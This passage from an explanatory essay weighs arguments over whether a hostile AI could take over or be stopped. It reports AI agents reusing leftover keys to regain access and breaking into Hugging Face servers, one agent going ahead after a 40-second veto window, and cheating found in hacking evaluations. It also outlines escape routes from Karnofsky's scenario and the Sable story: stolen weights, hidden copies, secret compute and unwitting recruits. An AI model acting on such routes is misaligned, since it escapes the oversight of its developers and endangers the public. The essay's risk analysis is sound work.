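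On 19 July, however, agents in a separate test run, which used a different model, found a key and some code that earlier agents had left behind. They used these to regain administrator access to the software store. Harmful activity therefore continued from one group of agents to the next without any single agent having to pursue it throughout.

The agents were also far from superintelligent. They found previously unknown flaws in commercial software, but they misunderstood how their own test worked and spent days on work that earned no points. They overwrote one another's work and confidently predicted computer restarts that never happened. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a plan and went ahead when no one replied.

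If the problem is mostly careless engineering, better safeguards should largely solve it, and OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is encouraging. But even if the number of agents willing to attack had fallen in the same proportion, from 700 to 7, those seven might have been enough to start the attack, though not to carry it out on the same scale. A single agent found both the exposed credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers. Amodei, who cited the incident when he called for slower progress, was worried about what a more capable swarm might do.

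OpenAI has since begun rewarding models in training for recognising that a task is impossible and either stopping or asking for help. It is also training them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. The company thinks future incidents may not resemble this one, so a good result on ExploitGym would not be enough. The training would also have to work on tasks unlike the ones used in training, particularly when a model could gain a lot by continuing.

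## How a hostile superintelligence could win

Hugging Face locked OpenAI's agents out of its servers two days after they broke in. The last premise of the argument for danger is that a superintelligence would be harder, or impossible, for people to stop.

### Winning by moves nobody foresees

People who argue that a hostile superintelligence could win often decline to say exactly how. AISafety.info, a website that introduces AI risk to newcomers, explains why by comparing the situation to a chess game against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. An ordinary player can predict that Carlsen will win but not which moves he will make, because anyone who could reliably predict his moves would play as well as he does. Similarly, people might be right to expect a superintelligence to beat them even if they can't describe its plan.

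The argument works only if there are many possible strategies to search through, as AISafety.info acknowledges. A child who knows noughts and crosses can draw against any opponent, however intelligent. War, finance and politics offer far more room for surprise. But it is impossible to check the winning plan for mistakes if nobody can describe it, so the argument depends heavily on comparisons with past contests between unequal opponents.

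In chess, the better strategist wins very reliably from an equal start, but a grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a good club player. In a conflict with an AI, people would start with the advantage, because they would have the armies, the power stations and the off switch. A chess program can also improve by playing itself millions of times, because all the rules are known and the whole board is visible. An AI could not rehearse a takeover as reliably, since no simulation would reproduce exactly how people and equipment respond.

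Humans also have power over chimpanzees despite being physically weaker. According to AISafety.info, humans would win even if all the world's chimpanzees united against an equal number of people. The comparison illustrates how the losing side may not understand the methods used against it, as a chimpanzee doesn't understand a tranquilliser dart. But a lone, unarmed person would probably lose a fight with a chimpanzee. Human power comes largely from tools and knowledge built up over many generations, and an AI's opponents would have those too. People also have a chance to design and test an AI and read its messages, which chimpanzees never had with humans.

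The conquest of Mexico is closer to the case of an AI that starts with few resources. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. The Aztecs were as intelligent as the Spaniards, so the example is more about technology and strategy than intelligence. Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies who wanted the Aztecs defeated, and smallpox killed many of the defenders. Even so, the Aztecs drove him out of the city once.

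Famous conquests are a biased sample because failed expeditions are less well known. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four survived. Still, the Spanish conquest of Mexico shows that a small force can sometimes defeat a large state by exploiting its divisions. An AI might likewise win by recruiting some people against others, without overpowering everyone itself.

### Speed, copies, coordination and breadth

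Besides having better judgement, an AI could think much faster than people. At 50 times human speed, which is within the range Amodei expects, it could do almost a year of thinking in a week. A government that took three days to agree on a response would give it the equivalent of five months to think. Amodei adds that the physical world may slow it down. Thinking faster does not make a parcel arrive sooner or cells grow more quickly, so speed helps most with work done entirely on computers.

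A surgeon or an engineer takes decades to train, but an AI could copy itself, and each copy would have all the skills of the original as soon as it started running. A human conspirator risks prison or death, whereas an AI would lose little if one copy were destroyed, so it could send a copy on a mission that would probably fail and keep others in reserve. To defeat it, people would have to find every copy that could start again.

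Human conspiracies often fail because members quarrel or inform on one another. Copies of an AI with the same weights might start with the same aims and have less to negotiate. But copies with different information can still interfere with each other, as the July agents did when they overwrote one another's work. Identical copies also share weaknesses, so a trick that deceives one may deceive them all.

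An AI with a wide range of skills could notice connections that a team of specialists might miss. Fewer people would also have to know about its plan. A human group that needs a programmer, a biologist, a lawyer and a banker has to recruit four people, any of whom might go to the police. An AI with all four skills would need people only for tasks it could not do itself.

### Enough copies without superintelligence

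Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AI might not need to be superintelligent to win. He leaves aside why AIs would attack and supposes that systems with roughly human abilities cooperate to overthrow humanity. He thinks they could succeed by rivalling people in numbers and resources.

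His estimate uses the fact that training a model takes vastly more computation than running it for a short time. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, and that one copy needs 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second to run. The computation used for training would therefore be enough for

10<sup>30</sup> / 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years

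of running time. Divided among copies, that is 300 million of them working for a year each. They would outnumber the employees of Intel or Google more than a thousandfold and equal about 6 percent of the world's working-age population.

Karnofsky adapted these figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra. His figure for the computing power needed to run a copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate. Using the central estimate but keeping his training figure would reduce the result to 30 million copies. However, Karnofsky notes that using the report's central assumptions throughout would give more than 300 million, because they also put the computing power needed for training much higher.

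Chan and colleagues' earlier estimate of twenty million researchers is a fifteenth of Karnofsky's, and even the top of their range, 200 million, is lower than his. The gap is unsurprising, since Karnofsky was imagining the hardware of about 2036, while Chan and colleagues were counting what one company has now. They conclude cautiously that a single developer could run the equivalent of "at least millions of top human researchers", compared with the thousands that leading companies employ.

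Both estimates cover only work done on computers. Twenty million researchers who could not act physically would still do a great deal of research, but they would not automatically be able to defeat eight billion people who control nearly all the world's land, weapons and machinery.

Karnofsky expects the population of AI copies to grow. The copies could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip, so there might soon be billions. He also assumes that AIs around the world coordinate, including the ones people rely on for defence. His argument depends heavily on this assumption, because if most AIs stayed loyal, the rebels would face an opposing workforce that might be larger than their own.

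The copies would also have to survive people switching off their servers. Karnofsky thinks they would need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they could run safely. Human allies might rent it in their own names, or the copies might secretly use a company's data centre while appearing to do their assigned work. Once the headquarters had enough weapons or allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, much as they hesitate to attack a small country.

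Keeping the number of AIs low would not necessarily prevent this. Carl Shulman, who discussed the essay with Karnofsky, compares a world full of unused computing power to dry tinder. A single escaped AI could copy itself onto rented or hacked machines and would face little competition for them.

### Hacking and self-copying

Hacking requires less from the physical world than almost any other way an AI could gain power. The AI needs a connection and a target with a security flaw. A successful attack could give it money, secrets or somewhere to run more copies of itself. But hacking can't directly move anything that no computer controls, and an owner who notices an intrusion can often disconnect the machine.

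The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this ability by telling models to attack simulated company networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to full takeover, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. It got stuck on that simulation's ordinary computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

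A newer version of the model did better within weeks. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI also measures the length of shorter hacking tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

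The simulated networks were small, and the models started with access to them. Nobody defended the networks, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. In July AISI also reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so some high scores may partly reflect shortcuts. With these reservations, the results set a rough minimum for a superintelligence's hacking ability, since it would presumably be a better hacker than present models.

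An AI trying to survive a shutdown would also have to copy itself. Hacking skill alone would not be enough, because the AI would have to obtain its own weights, find enough suitable chips, get the copy working and keep it running. A stolen laptop could not run a model as large as Kimi K3.

AISI tests these abilities with a set of evaluations called RepliBench. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider, and RepliBench simulates outside services where possible. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. But AISI concluded in December 2025 that models were unlikely to copy themselves successfully in real conditions.

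RepliBench tests the parts of the process separately. A model that can't do the parts probably can't do the whole, but AISI does not claim that a model that can do every part could put them together. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes an experiment that tests several steps in sequence. Researchers told AI agents to break into a target server and set up a working copy of their own model there, without further human help. The agents used open-weight Qwen models, so they did not have to steal the weights from a closely guarded company. Because the agents were told to copy themselves, the experiment tests their ability to do so and does not show whether they would choose to.

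### Money

An AI with money could buy much of what it could not take. AISafety.info gives the example of Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, who anonymously made billions. Nakamoto did not need to be human to do this. But Nakamoto has apparently never spent most of that fortune, and an AI would need to deal with the physical world to spend its money. Banks ask for identification, suppliers want a legal customer, and someone has to receive the goods.

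A human partner or a company set up in someone's name could deal with these problems. Renting computing power is even easier, because a customer can usually do it without appearing in person. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could earn money through financial trading and by inventing things. Ordinary work might be enough, since a million copies each making a profit of $10 a day would earn $3.65 billion a year.

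That profit could be hard to make if everyone else had similar AIs. Companies would compete to sell the same work, and its price would fall towards the cost of running the chips. A hidden AI would then have to steal, or do something valuable that other AIs could not. The money route is therefore most promising for a system well ahead of its rivals.

### Persuasion and recruitment

An AI could get people to act for it by paying them, deceiving them, threatening them or making honest offers. Karnofsky imagines AIs promising better treatment to people who help before the AIs take power. Recruits would do physical work, sign documents and enter buildings for an AI that couldn't do these things itself.

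The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which included 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the changes in agreement with those after a chat about a neutral topic.

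| Human persuaders | Increase in agreement they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000, but the AI beat them. They then spent another eight hours practising against it and studying what it would have said in their place, and still lost by about four points. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters did.

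This suggests that the AI won mainly by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when restricted. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were poor at telling them apart. Hackenburg and colleagues found no need to assume that the AI had special insight into human psychology to explain its lead. A superintelligence might have such insight, but these experiments are not evidence of it.

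In the fourth experiment, professional fundraisers or an AI encouraged people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

The effects mostly faded. In a follow-up 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were also paid volunteers writing to strangers, with little at stake. Persuading someone to give away 20 pence is very different from persuading an engineer to sabotage a power station.

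An AI looking for accomplices would need to persuade only a small fraction of the people it contacted. If one person in 10,000 would knowingly help it, it could find a thousand helpers by contacting ten million people. But if one in a hundred reported the approach, the authorities would receive 100,000 reports. The AI would therefore do better to conceal what it was, or to ask each person for something that seemed harmless. People already do small jobs for online clients they have never met, and few of them could tell that a delivery or a rented warehouse was part of a larger plan.

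### Weapons, factories and new technology

An AI can take direct control of a weapon or factory only if people have connected it to computers the AI can reach. Karnofsky expects people to do this widely because automation is profitable. AIs might already operate many vehicles, robots and military drones by the time they turned on their owners. If not, they might help manufacture robots with hidden flaws that let them take control later, or persuade a government to protect them in return for military help.

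Keeping such equipment running would be harder than seizing it. Drones need fuel or charged batteries, ammunition and spare parts. The AI itself would need electricity, cooling and replacement chips, which are made by a chain of specialised factories in several countries. Until robots could do all this work, the AI would depend on the people it was trying to defeat. It would have reason to keep them cooperative, or at least unaware, and to delay any open conflict.

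New technology could change this balance, which is why many scenarios rely on it. An AI might invent much better robots, manufacturing methods or weapons. Chan and colleagues say advanced AI might eventually make it possible to build machines that assemble things atom by atom. They also caution that even generally superhuman systems may not speed up technology very much, because someone still has to run the experiments and arrange supplies of unusual materials.

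An AI without a body could still run a laboratory by instructing its staff. By December 2025, every leading model that AISI tested gave better advice than human experts on troubleshooting biology and chemistry experiments. The AI would need a building, equipment and people willing to follow its instructions.

Biology is a particular concern because defence takes more physical work than attack. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus reproduces and spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to people one by one. Even if AI sped up the design of both equally, defenders might still be far behind.

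### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares combine most of these routes in the scenario at the centre of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It concerns an AI called Sable, built by a fictional company called Galvanic. In outline, the story goes like this:

1. Sable has a long-term memory and reasons in a form that people can't easily read. While working on difficult mathematical problems during a long run on a huge number of chips, it realises that it could get more of what it wants if Galvanic did not control it. It conceals this.
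2. Galvanic puts many copies to work for its customers. The copies cooperate secretly, steal Sable's weights and set up a version on computers that Galvanic doesn't know about.
3. The hidden version obtains money and uses it to gain more computing power. It recruits people, many of whom do not know what they are working for.
4. It arranges the release of an engineered disease that seems mild at first but later causes cancer on a vast scale. People give AI more computing power to find treatments, and more robots to replace lost workers.
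5. Sable works out how to become far more intelligent without losing its aims. It develops technology that people can't match and no longer needs them. Humanity dies out as Sable uses the Earth for its own purposes.

Sable is not superintelligent for most of the story. Like Karnofsky's AIs, it relies at first on numbers, speed and secrecy, and its greatest leap in intelligence comes after it has largely won.

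The escape in step 2 matters most. Until then, Galvanic can switch Sable off or retrain it. Afterwards, Sable can recover from many failures. If it loses money in the markets, it can try theft, and if one recruit goes to the police, it can find another. It can also wait for an opportunity, as long as nobody knows it has escaped.

The events of July 2026 make an unnoticed escape more believable than when the book came out. OpenAI took more than a week to connect its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. But Hugging Face had noticed an intruder much sooner. Sable would also have to avoid suspicion for far longer than a week, at every company whose machines it used.

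The escape would also weaken Sable. In the story, its ability depends partly on running on an enormous number of chips. A stolen copy would start with only the computing power it could rent or steal unnoticed, so it would think more slowly, or in fewer copies, when it most needed to outwit its pursuers. The copies still working for Galvanic's customers might help it, but each message to or from them could expose the plan.

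The disease in step 4 requires more to go right in the physical world than any earlier step. Hired staff would have to make something new that worked as intended, with little opportunity to test it openly. Doubts about this step do less damage to the argument, because Sable might make people depend on it in some other way, such as by selling them useful services for years.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a real superintelligence would find a better plan than any they could write, so they do not offer the story as a prediction. As in the chess argument, they think the ending is much easier to foresee than the path to it. A flaw in one step of the story therefore does not refute them, but the story can't confirm their view either, since they would expect the same ending if every step were different.

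## Why a hostile superintelligence might fail

Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares answer that some obstacles hinder any plan. Events are hard to predict, experiments take time, machines need electricity and spare parts, and the people under attack would fight back.

### Prediction and experiment

Some things are hard to predict however intelligent the forecaster is. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Measurements a million times as accurate would extend it by about 40. Human affairs may be no easier to predict, since a war or an election can depend on one person's decision. A plan like Sable's requires companies, governments and strangers to react as expected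 for years, and some of them probably wouldn't.

An AI would not need to foresee everything, because it could act, see what happened and adjust. People trying to predict the AI would face the same limits on foresight. Unpredictability hurts an attacker most when it gets only one attempt, as with a surprise attack that would reveal its intentions. A careful AI would therefore have reason to avoid or delay such gambles.

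The need for experiments may be a more serious limit. One critic of takeover stories, on a forum for effective altruists, doubts that more thinking would speed up science very much. Like Chollet, the critic sees no clear acceleration in science, although researchers publish over a hundred times as many articles a year as they did about seventy years ago. New technology also takes time to build. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. The critic expects that an early AGI would also need years to design and build a nanofactory, a hypothetical machine for making things at the molecular scale, and that secrecy would make the work harder.

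A reader replied that AIs would think and communicate much faster than human scientists, so their ideas would also build up faster. The reader's evidence included AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold can replace a great deal of laboratory work, but it learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades working out by experiment. An AI could probably get furthest by thought alone in fields where people have already collected plenty of data, and nobody has such data on weapons that don't exist yet.

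A randomized trial in 2025 tested whether AI helped novices do real laboratory work in biology. Of the novices with AI, 5.2 percent succeeded, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it. So few succeeded in either group that chance could easily explain the gap, but the trial gives no sign that the AI made novices competent. The trial used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date, and there seems to be no comparable trial of 2026 models.

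The result is consistent with AISI's finding that leading models gave better troubleshooting advice than experts, because a beginner with excellent advice may still contaminate the samples. An AI that hired trained technicians would avoid much of this problem, but it would depend on people who might understand what they were making. The need for experiments is therefore strong evidence against scenarios in which an AI invents a decisive weapon within days. It is weaker evidence against scenarios in which an AI can wait several years or win with existing technology.

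### Takeover without new technology

The same critic also complains that takeover stories skip the logistics of ordinary power. Governments can freeze an AI's bank accounts and blockade any territory it acquires. An AI that uses a human front man to inspire loyalty becomes dependent on him. Vladimir Putin controls a large state but still has great difficulty imposing his will on his neighbours, and an AI would have to work hard to gain even that much power. The critic thinks these problems could be solved.

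In 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz used a series of Twitter polls to find out which steps in an AI takeover people doubted. He asked readers to imagine a superintelligence loose on the internet that was much faster than people, able to copy itself and determined to kill everyone. To avoid the usual objections, he assumed it could not improve its own intelligence or invent anything fundamentally new. Its simple plan was to make money, pay people to do things, prevent rival superintelligences, keep gathering power, survive any attempt at a shutdown, put its own people in charge, automate the infrastructure and then kill everyone.

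Respondents were divided on whether the AI was favoured to succeed in its overall plan, with 34.1 percent saying yes and 49.1 percent saying no. They were also divided on whether the AI could prevent rival superintelligences, with 43.7 percent saying yes and 48.6 percent saying no. Mowshowitz thinks the plan depends mainly on preventing rivals, because those of similar ability could fight back.

The poll is weak evidence even about opinion. The respondents were Twitter users who happened to see it, and Mowshowitz says they reveal little about what the average person believes. He told them to assume at each step that the earlier ones had worked, but many evidently didn't. About a third doubted that the AI could kill everyone even after it had taken control of the world and automated everything it needed. Multiplying the answers for each step also gives the plan a much lower chance of success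 than respondents gave it as a whole.

A long plan can fail even when each step is likely to succeed. Ten independent steps with a 90 percent chance each would all succeed only about 35 percent of the time. But the steps in a takeover are not independent, because an AI capable of the early ones is more likely to manage the later ones. Critics of the takeover argument can make almost any plan look hopeless by multiplying many small doubts, and its supporters can make the plan look certain by treating the steps as a single question about ability.

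Poll answers can't show whether the plan would work, but they suggest that much of the disagreement remains even after ruling out new technology, because people still differ over whether the AI would face rivals. For someone who expects several comparable systems to keep one another in check, those rivals are a better reason to doubt the plan than the absence of nanofactories.

### Power, chips and repair

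An AI that killed everyone tomorrow would soon shut down, because it would still depend on people for power, cooling and new chips. Solar panels and batteries might keep some computers on for years, but the chips would gradually fail. If 5 percent failed each year and nobody made new ones, about 60 percent would be left after ten years and 36 percent after twenty. A superintelligence would presumably foresee this, so its dependence on people is a strong reason to expect it not to kill them early.

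Robots could eventually end the AI's dependence on people. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, treats progress in robotics and in frontier AI as converging trends that call for preparation. To replace people completely, robots would have to run data centres, mine metals, make chips and build more robots. If the AI needed a billion robots for all this, started with a million and doubled the number every year, it would need about ten years. People might do much of the building, because robots would be profitable long before they could replace everyone.

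Until then, the AI could rely on human workers. One reader of Mowshowitz's poll pointed out that people are cheaper and more versatile than any foreseeable machine, and feared that an AI might keep them in serfdom for thousands of years. Rulers have always depended on the people they ruled, which gives those people some leverage. Technicians can refuse to make repairs, for example, but a ruler who controls food and wages can punish them for refusing. The need for human labour therefore protects people's lives more than their freedom.

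An AI could also be patient. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction* argues that once people lose control they are likely to stay powerless, so an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans. This is a good reply for the period after a takeover, but waiting is risky before one, because each year gives the developers another chance to discover the AI's aims and retrain it, and gives other companies time to build a better AI.

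The objection also assumes that the AI wants to keep running. Gallow's milk-fetching superintelligence would not need a power station after delivering the milk, and an AI with a destructive aim might pursue that aim even if it would not survive. Such an AI would have less to lose by attacking early, though it would still need its machines to last until it had finished.

### Why extinction is harder than takeover

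The Observatory was replying to a 2025 RAND study on whether an AI could kill every human. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and all three were sceptics. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to prove themselves wrong by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, diseases or climate change. They considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would want to.

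| Route | Why it might leave survivors | What could overcome this |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear war** | The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not hit everyone or irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs | The team thought it most unlikely that anything would |
| **Disease** | A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive | Several diseases at once, plus some way of reaching communities that had isolated themselves |
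| **Climate change** | People could move to places that were still habitable, even the poles | A few hundred megatons of gases much more potent than carbon dioxide, made without international monitors stopping it |

The standard is demanding because, according to Vermeer, a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. An attack would have to kill all but one in two million people to leave only 4,000 of eight billion alive.

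Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would have to do four things to cause human extinction: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed so that it could pursue the survivors. But the team thought that someone could plausibly build an AI capable of all four, perhaps without intending to. The study therefore supports the view that extinction would be very difficult to bring about, but not that it is impossible.

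The Observatory objects that an AI already in control would have easier methods. It could order part of the population to kill the rest, or have a small group make weapons under a false pretext. Past genocides needed little technology once the killers had power over their victims. Another reader defended RAND, saying it had deliberately limited its study to methods that could cause extinction and had never meant to reassure anyone about lesser disasters. The two sides disagree mostly because RAND assumes an AI that has to hide from a functioning society and then overcome it, while the Observatory assumes one that has already done so.

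Vermeer says none of his scenarios could happen by accident. That seems right for hidden factories and combined epidemics, but an AI might not need to aim for extinction if it gradually destroyed the conditions for human life. People wiped out the passenger pigeon without intending to, and an AI that kept taking land and energy for its own purposes could do the same to people over a century or two. The study also starts from known threats, so it can't rule out a technology nobody has thought of, though experiment and construction would delay that too.

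None of this makes takeover much less likely. Mowshowitz argues that if an AI controls the future, a few survivors in bunkers have still lost it, because they could never rebuild. A nuclear war or epidemic that didn't kill everyone could still destroy the governments that might have resisted. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 10 percent could reasonably put the chance of extinction well below that, but the RAND study gives little reason to change the 10 percent.

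### Why intelligence is not the same as power

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case that very capable AI need not become very powerful. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They use "normal" to mean that people should stop thinking of AI as something like a separate species, not that AI is unimportant, since both of those inventions transformed the world.

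*Existential and/or Normal Technology* argues that the disagreement is mainly about the link between capability and power. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable system will almost inevitably be more powerful, so they concentrate on keeping control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not assume this. A brilliant adviser with no money, staff or legal authority can do very little, and people can decide whether to grant these things to an AI. On this view, safety depends mainly on institutions, incentives and regulation.

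Narayanan also expects AI's effects on the world to take decades to arrive. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he attributed this to the many bottlenecks between an increase in capability and its effects. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that gradual effects would not make AI like earlier technologies, because they might be gradual only at first. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* adds that profit and the rivalry between the United States and China will push AI past some of the bottlenecks.

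Many of the bottlenecks also apply only to lawful use. A hospital may take years to adopt a new system because it has to check that the system is safe, train its staff and satisfy regulators. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did none of this and gained access within days, though the access didn't last. An AI would need far more cooperation from people to run factories or command an army for years. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore convincing about physical and political power but less so about power over computers.

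Even where the argument holds, it may only postpone the danger. If companies and armies take thirty years to hand their work over to AI, an AI with hostile aims might be weak for most of that time but powerful by the end. Karnofsky's scenario, in which AIs already run much of the economy when they turn on their owners, is compatible with slow adoption, though the delay would give people decades to notice the problem.

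Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their framework in 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct and useful unless there was a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He thought people should take that possibility seriously but said he was not losing sleep over it. *At a glance*, a list of Narayanan and Kapoor's essays, summarises an earlier one as arguing that no threshold of capability will have sudden effects. It also lists an August 2026 piece that concludes from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

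The condition matters because a fast takeoff would be such a discontinuity. The framework is good evidence about what happens without an intelligence explosion, but someone who accepts everything Narayanan says about hospitals and businesses can still think that he has underestimated the chance of one.

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), published in September, discusses that summer's attack on Hugging Face and cases in which OpenAI agents communicated through an old wiki website and attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious code. AI safety researchers have largely seen these events as an alignment crisis. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between those researchers and cybersecurity specialists. By calling the events losses of control, they accept that people can lose control of a normal technology. The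 incidents do not refute their claim about power, because the agents never gained anything that their victims could not take back.

### Defenders with AI of their own

People facing a hostile superintelligence would have better tools than they have today. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* accepts that AI could help design a deadly virus, but argues that the same AI could rapidly develop a vaccine, or even a universal vaccine against all such threats. It makes the same argument about asteroids and runaway climate change, and concludes that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it.

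Even if AI is more likely to help than to harm, the chance of harm could still be too high. The vaccine example also leaves out the manufacturing and distribution delays that Chan and colleagues pointed out. Defenders are better placed in computer security. An AI that finds software flaws can help owners fix them before anyone attacks, and copying a fix costs almost nothing. But many owners install fixes late, and some industrial equipment is hard to update.

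How much defensive AI helps depends largely on how far ahead the hostile system is. If it is a few months ahead, thousands of slightly weaker systems with most of the world's chips might contain it. If it is far ahead, they may not understand what it is doing. The defensive systems would also have to be trustworthy, which is doubtful if they share a fault with the attacker.

### RAND's war games

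*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which RAND asked people to manage such a crisis. The researchers ran the two-hour exercise four times in 2025, each time with 11 to 14 participants, who played senior American officials advising the president. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest.

The exercise begins with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

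The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for instance against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They could not easily do both. The players therefore valued measures that would help no matter who was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

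The players also wanted to shut down dangerous machines but did not know which ones were vulnerable or whether the government could switch them off selectively. Private companies, some of them foreign, had built and deployed many of the machines. In one exercise, the players realised they might not be able to trust their telephones. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI once it had spread so far. They asked for faster ways to analyse AI systems, tougher infrastructure and a detailed plan prepared in advance, and said a private channel to Beijing would help.

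Much of their pessimism comes from the scenario, in which the AI has already escaped and spread before the players can act. RAND wanted to learn what officials would need in such a crisis, not to estimate who would win it. The finding about blame applies more widely, and the events of July 2026 support it. Hugging Face announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. If governments had suspected each other during those four days, they might have done serious damage.

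### Cutting off networks and computing power

An AI can't act without computers, so people might defeat it by shutting them down or disconnecting them. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) looks at what the United States could try if an AI had spread around the world and threatened human survival. He chose three measures that might have global reach and that one country could conceivably take alone at short notice.

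The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, sending out electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Nobody knows how well this would work, because buildings shield the equipment inside them and many modern devices have some protection. The pulses could also cripple the power grids and communications that people would need to keep fighting. Other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

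Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies of the AI to spread and coordinate. But nobody can turn it off from one place, because thousands of organisations in many countries run it and its designers built it to keep working when parts of it fail. A capable AI might also find connections that people had left open. A shutdown would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet themselves. It would also disrupt hospitals, banks and emergency services.

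The last measure is to release specialised AI programs against the rogue. One kind, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue needs. Another would hunt down the rogue and delete it. These programs would be more selective than a pulse or a shutdown, but nobody has shown that they would beat a sophisticated opponent. People might also lose control of them.

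Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has already spread worldwide, and that governments should plan together in advance and focus on preventing that spread. This conclusion applies only to the worst case. He deliberately left out local measures, such as dividing up networks or cutting power to particular data centres, which he thinks are probably essential to any wider strategy. If people know where the AI is running, cutting the power there is a much better option than a nuclear explosion in space.

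People might not act in time. Mowshowitz doubts that they would agree to shut down a superintelligence even if they knew it was loose. It would be doing useful work for many companies, and it could pay people to argue on its behalf. OpenAI's staff faced a much easier decision in June 2026, when they traced an alert to agents reaching forbidden parts of the network, and they let the test continue. A large, visible attack would be harder to ignore, but a patient AI would try to avoid making one.

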